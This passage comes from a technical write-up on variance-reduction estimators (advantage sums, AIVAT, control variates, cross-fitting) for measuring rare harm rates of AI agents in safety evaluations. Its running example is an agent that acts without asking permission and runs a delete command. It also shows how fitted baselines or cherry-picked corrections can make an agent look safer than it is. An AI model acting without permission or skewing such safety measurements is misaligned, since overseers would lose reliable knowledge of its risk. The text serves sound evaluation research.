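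A poor value function therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. If the evaluator swaps the two values in the permission example, predicting 16.2% harm after asking and 0.2% after acting alone, the estimate is still right on average, but its variance rises by 37%. The correction reduces variance as long as the predicted harm rate after acting alone exceeds the predicted rate after asking by less than 32 percentage points, which is twice the true gap.

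With a perfect value function, no within-task variance remains. Since $V(s_T)$ equals $Y$, the two cancel, and rearranging the sum gives

$$Y^* = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\,\bar V(s_t) - V(s_t)\,\right]$$

The true probability of harm at any state is the average of the true probabilities at the states that may follow. Using these true probabilities in the correction makes every bracket zero, so each run returns $V(s_0)$, the task's exact harm probability, regardless of what happened during the run. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses this property to test its software. In 200 hands of a small poker game, exact values were used to correct every step, and each corrected result matched the true mean to about 15 decimal places.

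Variance between tasks remains because $V(s_0)$ differs from task to task. An evaluator who draws tasks from a pool can treat that draw as one more random step, adding the pool's average of $V(s_0)$ and subtracting the value for the task drawn. This is the task-level correction.

The gain depends on how far into the run the corrections reach. At the permission step, predicted harm never exceeds 16.2%, so by the earlier ceiling no correction that stops there can remove more than about 15% of the variance. Now suppose that an agent acting alone causes harm exactly when it runs a certain delete command, which it does with probability 0.162. The evaluator can correct this choice too, adding 0.162 and then subtracting 1 if the agent runs the command or 0 if it doesn't:

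$$1 - 0.152 + (0.162 - 1) = 0.01 \qquad\qquad 0 - 0.152 + (0.162 - 0) = 0.01$$

Every run in which the agent acts alone now gives exactly 0.01, harmful or not. Together the two corrections remove 81% of the variance and lower the standard error to 0.10 points. Without them, reaching that standard error would take more than 10,000 runs. The remaining 19% of the variance comes from runs in which the agent asks permission and the outcome depends on the person's reply.

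### From card games to language models

Zinkevich and colleagues developed their estimator, the advantage sum, for poker, where the better player often loses. In one of their examples, Alice plays better than Bob, but her pair of jacks loses to his six and five because the next three cards include two sixes. The probabilities of the cards are known, so the evaluator can replace the effect of each deal with the average effect over all possible deals. The evaluator leaves the players' decisions alone because their probabilities are unknown.

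Zinkevich and colleagues' theory allows any mix of known and unknown events, and they mention the opposite case of a robot with known behaviour in an unknown environment. Evaluators of language-model agents are often in that position. They also prove that every estimator that stays unbiased whatever the unknown parties do is an advantage sum for some value function, so there is little point in looking for a cleverer formula. The true value function gives the lowest variance of any such estimator.

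*Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) splits the result of a game into the value of the starting position, skill and luck, and subtracts the luck. So that luck averages zero, it defines the value before each deal as the average of the values after it. The evaluator then needs a value function only for states that directly follow a chance event. The method corrects only for luck in the cards. Good poker players choose partly at random, so they can also be lucky in their own choices, and even a perfect value function does not remove that variance.

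AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, *AIVAT*, 2017), closes this gap by treating a player whose strategy is known as another source of chance and applying the same correction to that player's decisions. It also averages over the hidden cards that the player could have held, since an opponent who can't see those cards would have acted the same way. This averaging depends on hidden information and has no obvious counterpart when a single agent works through a task. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, present the whole family of methods as control variates and point out that AIVAT reduces to White and Bowling's method if no player's strategy is known.

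The potential estimator applies the idea to text. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token before drawing one. In *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use these probabilities to correct an estimate after the text is generated. Each token is a step, and the potential is a value function that takes the text so far as input. The term comes from reward shaping, a reinforcement learning technique that uses such a function to spread a final reward over earlier steps.

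All these methods rest on one identity, which holds for any run and any value function:

$$Y \;=\; \underbrace{V(s_0)}_{\text{start}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t \left[V(s_{t+1}) - \bar V(s_t)\right]}_{\text{luck}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t \left[\bar V(s_t) - V(s_t)\right]}_{\text{errors in } V}$$

The advantage sum and AIVAT's correction terms start from the outcome on the left and subtract the luck. The potential estimator adds up the start and the errors on the right, which gives the same number if every step has known probabilities. The methods differ mainly in what they treat as a step:

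| Method | A state is | Steps it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage sum, as used in poker | the game so far | cards |
| AIVAT | the game so far, averaged over hidden cards | cards and the choices of players with known strategies |
| Potential estimator | the text so far | every token, including the marker that ends the text |

Reinforcement-learning researchers derived the same identity in a different way. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021) shows that the expected total reward stays the same after subtracting any function of the agent's actions that averages zero under the agent's own action probabilities. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) then splits a run's total reward into its starting value, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of the environment. It calls the agent's part skill because training should reward good actions. But an evaluator estimating the harm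 rate of a fixed agent should count the agent's random choices as luck.

Replacing a random quantity with its average reduces that quantity's variance, but doing this to each term of a sum can increase the variance of the sum, because it also changes how the terms vary together. Re and colleagues give a counterexample for an earlier method of measuring how far two language models' predictions differ. That method averages each token's contribution over the possible next tokens, and its inventors believed they had proved that this never increases variance. Re and colleagues fix the problem by multiplying the whole correction by the usual control variate coefficient.

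### Which probabilities the evaluator needs

The proof requires the true probability of every possible next step, given everything in the run so far. For a language model, these are the probabilities the software used to sample the token, which often differ from the model's raw output. Most systems apply a temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely when it is below 1. Many also discard the least likely tokens.

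Using raw token probabilities instead of sampling probabilities can seriously distort the estimated harm rate. Suppose a single token decides whether the agent asks permission, and the software samples at a temperature of 0.7. A 5% sampling probability of acting alone then corresponds to a raw probability of about 11.3%. An evaluator who uses the raw figure adds 0.063 × 0.16, or 1.0 percentage point, to the average outcome and reports a harm rate of 2% for an agent whose true rate is 1%. Errors from ignoring truncation can also add up over a run. If the software always discards a token with a raw probability of 0.1% that would lead to a predicted harm of 50%, using raw probabilities adds about 0.05 points at each such step, or 5 points over 100 steps.

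A decision such as asking permission usually takes many tokens, and the model has no single stored probability for it. The evaluator can correct for chance at each token instead, but scoring every possible next token at every step would take a lot of compute. To reduce this, the evaluator can give separate values to a few important tokens and one shared value to all the others. Any value function keeps the estimate unbiased, so this shortcut affects only how much the variance falls. Correction is harder for agents that write out their reasoning, because the reasoning may settle the choice before the agent names a command. The command's probability is then close to 0 or 1, and correcting for it changes almost nothing. The chance variation is in the reasoning instead, where harm is harder to predict.

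Many steps in an agent's run have unknown probabilities, such as a search engine's results, a person's reply or the actions of another company's agent. The evaluator leaves these steps out of the sum, as AIVAT does with unknown opponents. Their random variation stays in the estimate but does not bias it. In test environments, some of these probabilities are known. An evaluator who programs a simulated server to fail one time in ten can correct for whether it fails. If a second language model plays the user, its token probabilities may also be available.

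Before seeing how a step turns out, the evaluator also has to decide whether to correct it. If the evaluator corrects only the runs in which the agent acts alone, because those look suspicious, they subtract 0.152 from the estimate for each of those runs but never add the 0.008 that the other runs should get. The average estimate then falls by 0.05 × 0.152, or 0.76 percentage points, to 0.24%, and the agent looks about four times safer than it is. Li, Chen and Huang state explicitly that the rule for choosing steps may depend on anything that happened before the step. For example, the evaluator can correct only choices where the most likely option has a probability below 99%, because that probability is known before the draw.

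### When the probabilities are hidden

Some companies let outsiders use a model but return only the text it writes. Re and colleagues note that their estimator doesn't apply there. The evaluator can still estimate $\bar V(s_t)$ by returning to the same point in the run, drawing $k$ fresh next steps and averaging their predicted values. The fresh steps come from the same distribution as the real one, so the correction

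$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} V(s_t, a_j) \;-\; V(s_{t+1})$$

still averages zero. The evaluator doesn't have to finish the extra branches, only to predict the harm that would follow from each.

The average of $k$ draws is itself noisy, with a variance $1/k$ that of a single predicted value. When predictions are accurate, this noise adds back $1/k$ of the variance that the correction removed. With a single fresh draw, the correction therefore gives no net reduction, and with four it keeps three-quarters of the reduction. A coefficient below 1 does better. Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification*, derive the best coefficient for control variates with estimated means. Here it is $k/(k+1)$, which keeps a fraction $k/(k+1)$ of the reduction.

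The extra draws also cost compute. Suppose the permission step is one of 50 equally expensive steps, so that each fresh draw costs 2% of a run:

| Fresh draws per run | Variance removed, coefficient 1 | Variance removed, best coefficient | Cost of equal precision, compared with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 6.1% | 96% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 8.2% | 95% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 9.8% | 97% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 11.2% | 107% |
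| None, exact probabilities | 12.3% | 12.3% | 88% |

The last column uses the best coefficient and leaves out the compute needed for the value function. Even at the best setting, resampling saves only about 5%, and with ten draws the evaluator would do better to run the agent more often.

Redrawing every step reduces variance no more efficiently than running the same tasks more times. With $k$ fresh draws at each step, the agent does $k+1$ times as much work, and even a perfect value function only divides the within-task variance by $k+1$, as extra runs would. Resampling helps more than extra runs only at steps that account for a much larger share of the variance than of the work. With one fresh draw, a step's share of the variance must be nearly twice its share of the work.

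To redraw the agent's own next step, the evaluator only has to send the model the same context again. Redrawing a tool's response requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the environment from which a run can restart, but it lets the evaluator correct for tools whose probabilities nobody knows. *SPROUT* (2026), a paper on training software-engineering agents, describes a system that saves the disk and the matching conversation after each turn. The system forbids background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on the disk. *RippleCP* (2026), which also restarts coding agents from checkpoints, leaves running processes out of them and reports an average of 4.4 seconds to create a checkpoint and 9.7 seconds to restore one.

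An imperfect copy can cause bias because the fresh steps come from a different distribution. If the agent acted alone 7% of the time after a restart instead of 5%, the correction would add 0.02 × 0.16, or 0.32 percentage points, to a true rate of 1%. The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, also saves running processes and the browser's memory, and can start several branches from one checkpoint. It has to close open network connections when it restores a run. According to the paper, its consistency tests do not prove that the restored state is fully equivalent, especially where outside services are involved. Restoring a person is harder still, because nobody can reliably make someone forget a game they have already played, as Zinkevich and colleagues remark about card players. The luck in a human reply therefore usually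 stays in the estimate.

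## How a baseline comes to bias the estimate

So far the evaluator has fixed the baseline before seeing any outcomes. An evaluator who has no classifier from an earlier agent may instead train one on the 2,000 runs at hand and then use it to correct those same runs. Lee and Kim call this "double dipping". The resulting bias can be negligible or as large as the harm rate, depending on what the evaluator fits.

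### The gap between seen and unseen tasks

Let $\hat f$ be a baseline trained on the runs, $X_i$ the task in run $i$, and $\mu(\hat f)$ the average of $\hat f$ over the whole distribution of tasks. With a coefficient of one, the corrected estimate and its bias are

$$\hat p = \bar Y - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(X_i) + \mu(\hat f), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat p] - p = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(\hat f) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(X_i)\right]$$

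The bias is the expected gap between the baseline's true mean and its average on the test runs. This gap averages zero for a baseline fixed in advance. If the evaluator trains $\hat f$ on the test tasks, those tasks are no longer a random sample independent of $\hat f$, and the gap may not average zero. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) can prove their estimate unbiased only because they predict each case used in the correction with a model that was not trained on it.

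A second way of writing the bias makes its size easier to judge. Imagine replacing run $i$ with a fresh run on a fresh task and training again. The new baseline, $\hat f^{(i)}$, has never seen task $X_i$, so its expected prediction there equals the expected true mean. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] - p = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\left[\hat f(X_i) - \hat f^{(i)}(X_i)\right]$$

If training on a run tends to raise the prediction for that run's task, the estimate is too low by the average rise. *Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Experiments Motivated by Higher-Order Influence Functions* (2024) calls this effect in regression "own observation bias."

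Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same replacement test in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* to work out when reusing the data is safe. One sufficient condition is that replacing a single run changes the predictions by an amount that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and that the predictor converges as the data grow. The confidence intervals are then valid in large samples, though the estimate may not be exactly unbiased.

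### A predictor that memorises

Suppose the training algorithm is flexible enough to memorise the 20 harmful tasks, so that the predictor outputs 1 on those tasks and 0 on every other task. All 2,000 residuals $Y_i - \hat f(X_i)$ are then zero. The pool consists of fresh tasks, so the mean prediction over the pool is also zero. The evaluator therefore reports a harm rate of 0%, even though the agent did harm on 20 of the 2,000 tasks.

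The bias formula gives the same answer. Training on a harmful run raises the prediction for that run from 0 to 1, and 1% of runs are harmful, so the bias is −1 percentage point. When a predictor reproduces its training labels exactly, the residuals are all zero, so they can't be used to detect its mistakes on new tasks. The estimate is then just the average prediction over the pool, as Chernozhukov and colleagues point out.

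The reported precision is wrong too. The evaluator estimates the variance from the spread of the residuals and the spread of the pool predictions, and here neither varies at all. The standard error therefore comes out as zero. Less extreme predictors give less absurd results, which are harder to spot:

| Predictor, with a true harm rate of 1% | Average reported rate | Reported standard error (points) |
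|---|---|---|
| 0 on every task, fixed in advance | 1.0% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 on the 20 harmful tasks, 0 elsewhere | 0.5% | 0.11 |
| 1 on the 20 harmful tasks, 0 elsewhere | 0% | 0 |
| The same, with a pool of 20,000 that includes the test tasks | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1 on the 20 harmful tasks, 0 on the other test tasks, the observed rate on new tasks | 1.0% | 0 |

In the fourth row, the 20 memorised tasks make up 0.1% of the pool. A reader would see a rate of 0.1% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.06% to 0.14%, and nothing in those figures would look suspicious.

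In the last row, the predictor memorises the test tasks but outputs the observed harm rate for all others, so the estimate equals the plain average. That estimate is unbiased, but its true standard error is still 0.22 points, not zero. The false precision therefore comes from memorising, while the bias depends on what the predictor outputs for unfamiliar tasks. For a rare harm, a classifier's output on those tasks will often be close to zero.

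In Lee and Kim's simulations, a learned baseline made estimates look more precise than they were, with almost no bias. They drew 50 labelled cases from a population of 500, fitted a flexible curve to those 50, and used it to correct the same 50. In two designs, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean only 57.9% and 41.8% of the time, although the average error was close to zero. In the second design, the typical error was 0.52, compared with 0.23 for the plain average, yet the reported interval was about 40% shorter. With 600 labelled cases out of 2,000, coverage rose to 94.5% and 92.9%. Their outcomes were continuous measurements, not rare yes-or-no events, so these percentages don't apply directly to harm rates.

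### Fitting a single coefficient

Same-data fitting is much less dangerous when the evaluator fixes the baseline in advance and estimates only its coefficient from the runs. The corrected estimate is $\bar Y - \hat c\,(\bar B - \mu_B)$, where $\hat c$ is the sample covariance of outcome and baseline divided by the sample variance of the baseline. Since $\bar B - \mu_B$ averages zero, the bias is

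$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] - p = -\operatorname{Cov}(\hat c, \bar B)$$

To see how large this is, let $e_i$ be the residual of run $i$ from the best straight-line prediction over the whole distribution. To a first approximation,

$$\hat c - c^* \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma_B^2}\sum_i (B_i - \mu_B)\,e_i, \qquad \bar B - \mu_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (B_j - \mu_B)$$

When the two sums are multiplied, terms from different runs average zero and only those with $i = j$ remain. This leaves

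$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] - p \approx -\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(B - \mu_B)^2\, e\right]}{n\,\sigma_B^2}$$

*Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* (Lin, 2013) gives a version of this formula, based on work by Cochran, for samples from a finite population. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ and the standard error in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias soon becomes smaller than the standard error.

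For example, suppose a risk score is 0 for 90% of tasks, 1 for 9% and 2 for the remaining 1%, and harm follows in 0.056%, 5% and 50% of runs respectively. The overall rate is again 1%. Harm rises faster than a straight line, so the residuals at the highest score are positive on average, and those large deviations dominate the formula. The expectation in the numerator is 0.0055 and the variance of the score is 0.118, so with 2,000 runs the bias is

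$$-\frac{0.0055}{2000 \times 0.118} \approx -0.000023$$

The bias is −0.0023 percentage points, about 1% of the standard error. It makes the agent look safer than it is, but by too little to notice.

This leading term is exactly zero when $B$ is a yes-or-no flag. Because $B$ then takes only two values, a straight line can match the average outcome at both. The residual therefore averages zero among flagged tasks and among unflagged tasks. Since $(B-\mu_B)^2$ is constant within each group, its product with the residual also averages zero.

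Statisticians have argued about this bias mainly in randomised experiments, where regression corrects for chance differences between treatment groups. Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, identified a bias term of order $1/n$ as one of several objections to the practice. Lin replied that the term is usually far too small to matter. In data on the grades of 157 male students offered support, some with financial incentives as well, he estimated a bias of −0.0002 on a four-point scale, against a standard error of 0.146. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) also finds that, for bounded outcomes such as a harm indicator, estimating the coefficient gives the same large-sample variance as knowing its best value.

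Skewed baselines call for more caution. In *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Regression-Adjusted Estimators in Randomized Trials*, Kelley and Wager (2026) simulate an experiment in which a few cases have very large feature values and noisier outcomes. With 500 cases, fitting a separate slope for each treatment group gave a 7% higher mean squared error than fitting a shared slope. They also find that a common formula for the standard error can make confidence intervals much too narrow in such data. Risk scores for rare harms tend to follow the same pattern, since most tasks score near zero and outcomes vary most on the few tasks with high scores.

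### Averages within fixed groups

With a flag and a fitted coefficient, the corrected estimate is the same as a weighted average of the harm rates in the two groups:

$$\hat p = \mu_B\,\bar Y_{\text{flagged}} + (1 - \mu_B)\,\bar Y_{\text{unflagged}}$$

In the earlier sample, 70 tasks were flagged and 23 runs were harmful. If 18 of the harmful runs were on flagged tasks, the estimate is 0.03 × 18/70 + 0.97 × 5/1930, or 1.02%, compared with 1.03% when the coefficient was fixed in advance.

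This is post-stratification, or weighting the groups correctly after drawing the sample. *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu, 2012) shows that it is nearly as efficient as fixing the number of cases in each group beforehand. Once the number of runs in each group is known, every group average is an unbiased estimate of that group's harm rate, so their weighted average is unbiased too. The outcomes help determine the baseline here, but this causes no bias because harmful runs raise a group's average, harmless runs lower it, and within a fixed group these effects cancel on average.

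The argument needs at least one run in every group. With 2,000 runs and a flag on 3% of tasks, the chance of drawing no flagged task is effectively zero. Finer groups are another matter. Suppose the evaluator divides the tasks into equally large groups and counts any group without runs as harmless:

| Number of groups | Average runs per group | Chance that a group is empty | Average reported harm rate |
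|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | under 0.01% | 1.00% |
| 200 | 10 | under 0.01% | 1.00% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 13.5% | 0.86% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 0.63% |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.10% |

These averages hold regardless of how the harm is spread over the groups. As the groups get smaller, the group averages approach the memorising predictor, and the reported rate falls towards zero. Filling each empty group with the overall average would remove most of the bias but not the false precision. A run that is alone in its group always has a residual of zero. With 1,000 groups, the average squared residual understates the true variance within groups by 43%.

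The evaluator must also define the groups without looking at the outcomes. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2013) studies experiments in which researchers fit a predictor of the outcome, group participants by its predictions, and compare outcomes within each group. The results can be substantially biased when researchers fit the predictor to all the untreated participants and then reuse those participants' outcomes in the comparison. A group such as "tasks that my classifier scores above 0.5" is therefore safe only if the classifier's training data did not include the runs being evaluated.

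### Many features and 20 harmful runs

When only 20 of the 2,000 runs in the training data are harmful, the effective sample size for predicting harm is closer to 20. A predictor can memorise all the outcomes by recording which 20 runs were harmful, which takes about 158 bits of information. It would take nearly 2,000 bits if half the runs had been harmful. A model too simple to memorise a balanced set of outcomes may therefore be able to memorise these.

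Even a list of keywords can bias the estimate. Task descriptions are full of file names, product names and other rare words, so each of the 20 harmful tasks probably contains a word that no other test task contains. A classifier that flags any task containing one of those 20 words flags exactly the 20 harmful runs in the test set, so all its residuals are zero. If each word appears in one of every 10,000 tasks overall, the classifier flags 0.2% of a fresh pool. With a pool of 20,000 tasks, the evaluator reports a harm rate of 0.2% instead of 1%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points.

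Linear regression can also bias the estimate. With $k$ features, the leading bias has a term for each feature, and *Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Experiments Motivated by Higher-Order Influence Functions* puts the total at order $k/n$. The corresponding formula in Kelley and Wager's analysis multiplies each residual by the sum of the task's squared standardised features, which is largest for unusual tasks. If a feature marks one task in 1,000, its squared standardised value for that task is about 1,000, so harmful runs on such tasks can have a large effect on the estimate.

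An embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text, can have more than 1,000 entries. A regression on all of them could fit the 20 harmful runs almost perfectly. This may be called "regression adjustment", as may a baseline with only one or two fitted numbers, but only the smaller baseline can be expected to have negligible bias here.

### Choosing among baselines

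An evaluator can fit a baseline to the runs without training anything, by choosing it after seeing the estimates. Suppose they have ten classifiers from earlier projects, all fixed in advance with exactly known means. Each gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate when used as the baseline. If the evaluator computes all ten estimates and reports the lowest, the result is biased, because the lowest of ten noisy estimates is usually too low.

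Suppose each classifier flags 3% of tasks and has the same coefficient as before, 0.247, and the corrections from any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.5. Each correction then has a standard deviation of 0.094 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates is on average 0.10 percentage points too low, so for an agent with a harm rate of 1%, the evaluator reports 0.90% on average. The evaluator introduces this bias of half a standard error without changing any predictions.

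Choosing the baseline with the smallest reported standard error also uses the outcomes, though less obviously. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 candidate keywords that have nothing to do with harm, each found in 0.5% of tasks. By chance, one or two of them will appear in three of the 20 harmful tasks. Such a word looks like a useful predictor because about 23% of the test tasks that contain it led to harm. It also appears in about 12.9 test tasks instead of the expected 10, because the evaluator selected it for its extra appearances. Adjusting for the excess, as if the test set contained too many risky tasks, lowers the estimate by 0.03 percentage points. The error from one word is small, but the errors accumulate if the evaluator keeps adding words that seem to help.

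Using the same outcomes to choose a baseline and to correct it can do almost no harm if the choice is limited. Chernozhukov and colleagues combined several predictors of participants' outcomes in a trial of cash payments, choosing weights to minimise the estimated variance. They trained the predictors without the cases to be corrected but chose the weights using those cases' outcomes, so the estimate was no longer exactly unbiased. Over 500 resampled data sets, their 95% intervals still contained the benchmark 94.7% of the time on average.

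The risk of bias grows with the number of baselines available and with the evaluator's interest in the answer. Kim and Sandholm made the same poker players appear to be both winners and losers by tuning a baseline on the results it corrected. Lin calls the unadjusted comparison the "hands above the table" estimate because the evaluator clearly didn't search through alternatives to get it. Publishing the uncorrected harm rate next to the corrected one lets readers see how much the choice of baseline changed the result.

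### A pool with the wrong tasks

Cross-fitting and other procedures can repair same-data fitting, but they can't help when the pool has the wrong mix of tasks. If the pool's baseline mean is $\mu_{\text{pool}}$ instead of $\mu_B$, the bias is

$$c\,(\mu_{\text{pool}} - \mu_B)$$

In the earlier case, where 4% of the pool's tasks are flagged instead of 3%, the average estimate rises from 1% to about 1.25%. If only 2% were flagged, it would fall to 0.75%. More runs narrow the interval without removing this bias. With 50,000 runs, the standard error falls to 0.04 percentage points and the 95% interval spans about 1.17% to 1.33%, which excludes the true rate of 1%.

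Such a mismatch can easily arise when an evaluator removes broken tasks from the benchmark but not from the pool, or generates the pool with a language model that writes risky scenarios more often than the people who wrote the benchmark did. The pool and the benchmark can differ as long as the baseline has the same average on both.

Comparing the flagged shares is a sensible check, but with 2,000 runs it often misses a real difference. If 4% of the tasks in the pool were flagged, the evaluator would expect 80 flagged test tasks, but the runs would contain 60 on average. A standard significance test at the 5% level detects this difference only about 60% of the time. Otherwise, the evaluator attributes the shortage of flagged tasks to chance and corrects for it, which biases the estimate.

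Sometimes the pool represents the target population but the test runs do not. If the evaluator wants the harm rate for a population in which 4% of tasks are flagged, then 1.25% is the correct answer, provided that the harm rates for flagged and unflagged tasks are the same there as in the test. If the baseline does not match these group rates, the evaluator also has to reweight the residuals. Each flagged run gets a weight of 4/3, because flagged tasks are 4/3 as common in the target population as in the test, and each unflagged run gets a weight of 0.96/0.97. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate for any fixed predictor if the weights are known. If the weights are wrong, the bias is the average product of the error in the weight and the error in the prediction.

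### Errors in the recorded outcome

The control-variate proof shows only that the estimate has the same expected value as the recorded outcome. If a language-model judge records the outcomes and sometimes gets them wrong, the estimate is unbiased for the rate at which the judge reports harm. Suppose the judge marks a share $s$ of harmful runs as harmful, and also a share $a$ of harmless ones. Its rate is

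$$q = s\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

When the true harm rate is 1%, a seemingly accurate judge that catches 90% of harmful runs and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones gives a $q$ of 0.9% + 0.99%, or 1.89%. In 2,000 runs, it would mark about 38 as harmful, of which about 20 would be false alarms. A judge that has no false alarms but misses one harmful run in five would instead give a $q$ of 0.8%. Even a perfect baseline or an enormous pool would not change these figures.

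The bias also distorts comparisons between agents. If a second agent had a true harm rate of 0.5%, its estimated rate using the first judge would be 1.45%. The first agent does harm twice as often, but its estimated rate is only 1.3 times as high.

In the earlier arrangement, a cheap judge supplied the baseline and a careful human reviewer supplied the outcome, so the judge's mistakes cancelled on average. They don't cancel when the judge supplies the outcome. A language model used as the baseline may share the judge's mistakes, such as treating every task that mentions passwords as dangerous. Its predictions then correlate more strongly with the judge's verdicts, which reduces the variance further and gives the evaluator a narrower interval around 1.89%.

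If the evaluator knows $s$ and $a$, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q - a}{s - a} = \frac{0.0189 - 0.01}{0.9 - 0.01} = 0.01$$

To learn $s$ and $a$, people have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, and for a rare harm they have to measure the false-alarm rate $a$ very precisely. If the evaluator believes that $a$ is 1.5% when it is 1%, the formula gives a harm rate of 0.44%, less than half the true rate.

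## Procedures that let a baseline be learned without bias

Fitting a baseline to the same runs it corrects causes bias because each run's outcome influences the prediction used to correct it. An evaluator can prevent this by correcting each run only with a baseline trained without that run. Procedures for doing this differ in where the training data come from and how many runs remain for the estimate.

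### Freezing a baseline from earlier agents

The evaluator trains a classifier on an earlier agent's runs and stores it with its coefficient before starting the new agent. The new outcomes cannot affect the stored classifier, so the proof for a baseline fixed in advance applies unchanged. This procedure takes the least effort and is the easiest for an outsider to check, since a dated copy of the classifier shows that it was made before the new runs.

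Old training data can make the estimate less precise, though. Suppose the new agent does harm on 10% of flagged tasks and 0.72% of the others, which again gives 1% overall. The best coefficient is now 0.093. The stored one, 0.247, is more than twice that, so the correction raises the estimate's variance by about 4%, although the estimate is still right on average.

### Splitting the runs

An evaluator whose old runs are missing or out of date can train on part of the new evaluation and estimate the harm rate from the rest. The remaining runs play no part in training, so the estimate is unbiased. Zrnic and Candès call this potentially wasteful because the training runs then drop out of the estimate. If a share $s$ of the runs goes to training, the variance ratio compared with a plain average of all the runs is

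$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-s}$$

so splitting pays only if the baseline removes more than a share $s$ of the variance. A flag as good as the earlier one removes 18%. The evaluator could therefore spend at most 360 of the 2,000 runs on training, and those would contain about four harmful ones.

The evaluator can recover some of the loss by averaging the corrected rate from one half with the plain rate from the other. If training on 1,000 runs somehow produced a baseline as good as the flag, the variance would be 9% below that of the plain average. Swapping the roles of the halves, so that both are corrected, would give the full 18% reduction. Cross-fitting is based on this swap.

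### Cross-fitting

With ten folds, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the 2,000 runs at random into ten folds of 200.
2. For each fold, train a baseline on the other 1,800 runs, which contain about 18 harmful ones.
3. Subtract that baseline's predictions from the outcomes in the fold, and add back its average over the pool.
4. Average the ten results.

Write $I_k$ for the runs in fold $k$ and $\hat f_k$ for the baseline trained without them. The estimate from fold $k$ is

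$$\hat p_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat f_k(\tilde X_j) + \frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k}\left(Y_i - \hat f_k(X_i)\right)$$

Now hold $\hat f_k$ fixed. The runs in the fold and the tasks in the pool are still random draws that had no influence on it, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat p_k \mid \hat f_k\right] = \mu(\hat f_k) + p - \mu(\hat f_k) = p$$

The estimates from the ten folds depend on one another because any two baselines share most of their training runs. Their average is still unbiased, since each estimate has expected value $p$. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that this holds exactly at every sample size, whatever algorithm produces the baselines.

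That includes the predictor that memorises the harmful tasks. In each fold it has memorised only harmful tasks from the other nine, so it outputs 0 on all 200 held-out tasks and on the whole pool. The corrected estimate is then identical to the plain average and centres on 1%. The same repair works for the other predictors that gave false results:

| Predictor | Fitted on the same runs | Cross-fitted |
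|---|---|---|
| 1 on memorised harmful tasks, 0 elsewhere | 0%, standard error 0 | 1.0%, standard error 0.22 |
| All test tasks memorised, observed rate elsewhere | 1.0%, standard error 0 | 1.0%, standard error 0.22 |
| Flag for any of the rare words in harmful tasks | 0.2%, standard error 0.03 | 1.0%, standard error 0.24 |

Cross-fitting removes bias from the estimates but doesn't improve the predictors. The predictor that memorises its training data doesn't make the estimate more precise, and the one based on rare words raises the variance by 18%, because all its alarms on new tasks are false.

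The proof also requires that no baseline be trained on tasks in the pool. If a pool of 20,000 tasks includes the 2,000 test tasks, each memorising baseline outputs 1 on the 18 pool tasks it trained on. This raises the average estimate by 0.09 percentage points, to 1.09%. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving each baseline's own training tasks out of its pool average.

For the standard error, Chernozhukov and colleagues average the ten baselines' predictions on each pool task, because all ten use the same pool. They then add two variances:

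$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{N}\,\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}_{\text{pool}}\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\hat f_k(\tilde X_j)\right) + \frac{1}{n}\,\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}_{\text{runs}}\!\left(Y_i - \hat f_{k(i)}(X_i)\right)$$

where $k(i)$ is the fold that contains run $i$. An interval built from this formula needs more than an unbiased estimate. The baselines must also settle down as the data grow, although they may settle on a wrong prediction rule. Zrnic and Candès need a similar stability condition, which they admit is difficult to verify for complex models. It is more likely to fail if every run forms its own fold, which would also mean training 2,000 baselines to gain about two more harmful runs for each.

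The estimate varies slightly with the random division into folds, so an evaluator who tries many divisions and reports the lowest estimate reintroduces selection bias. Fixing the random seed beforehand prevents this.

### What a fitted coefficient costs

Even a single fitted number adds some variance. Mani and colleagues give the exact amount for an evaluator who has a frozen baseline and a very large pool, estimates the coefficient on each half of the runs, and uses it to correct the other half. Writing $\sigma_{YB}$ for the covariance of outcome and baseline and $\hat\sigma_{YB}$ for its estimate from one half, the variance is

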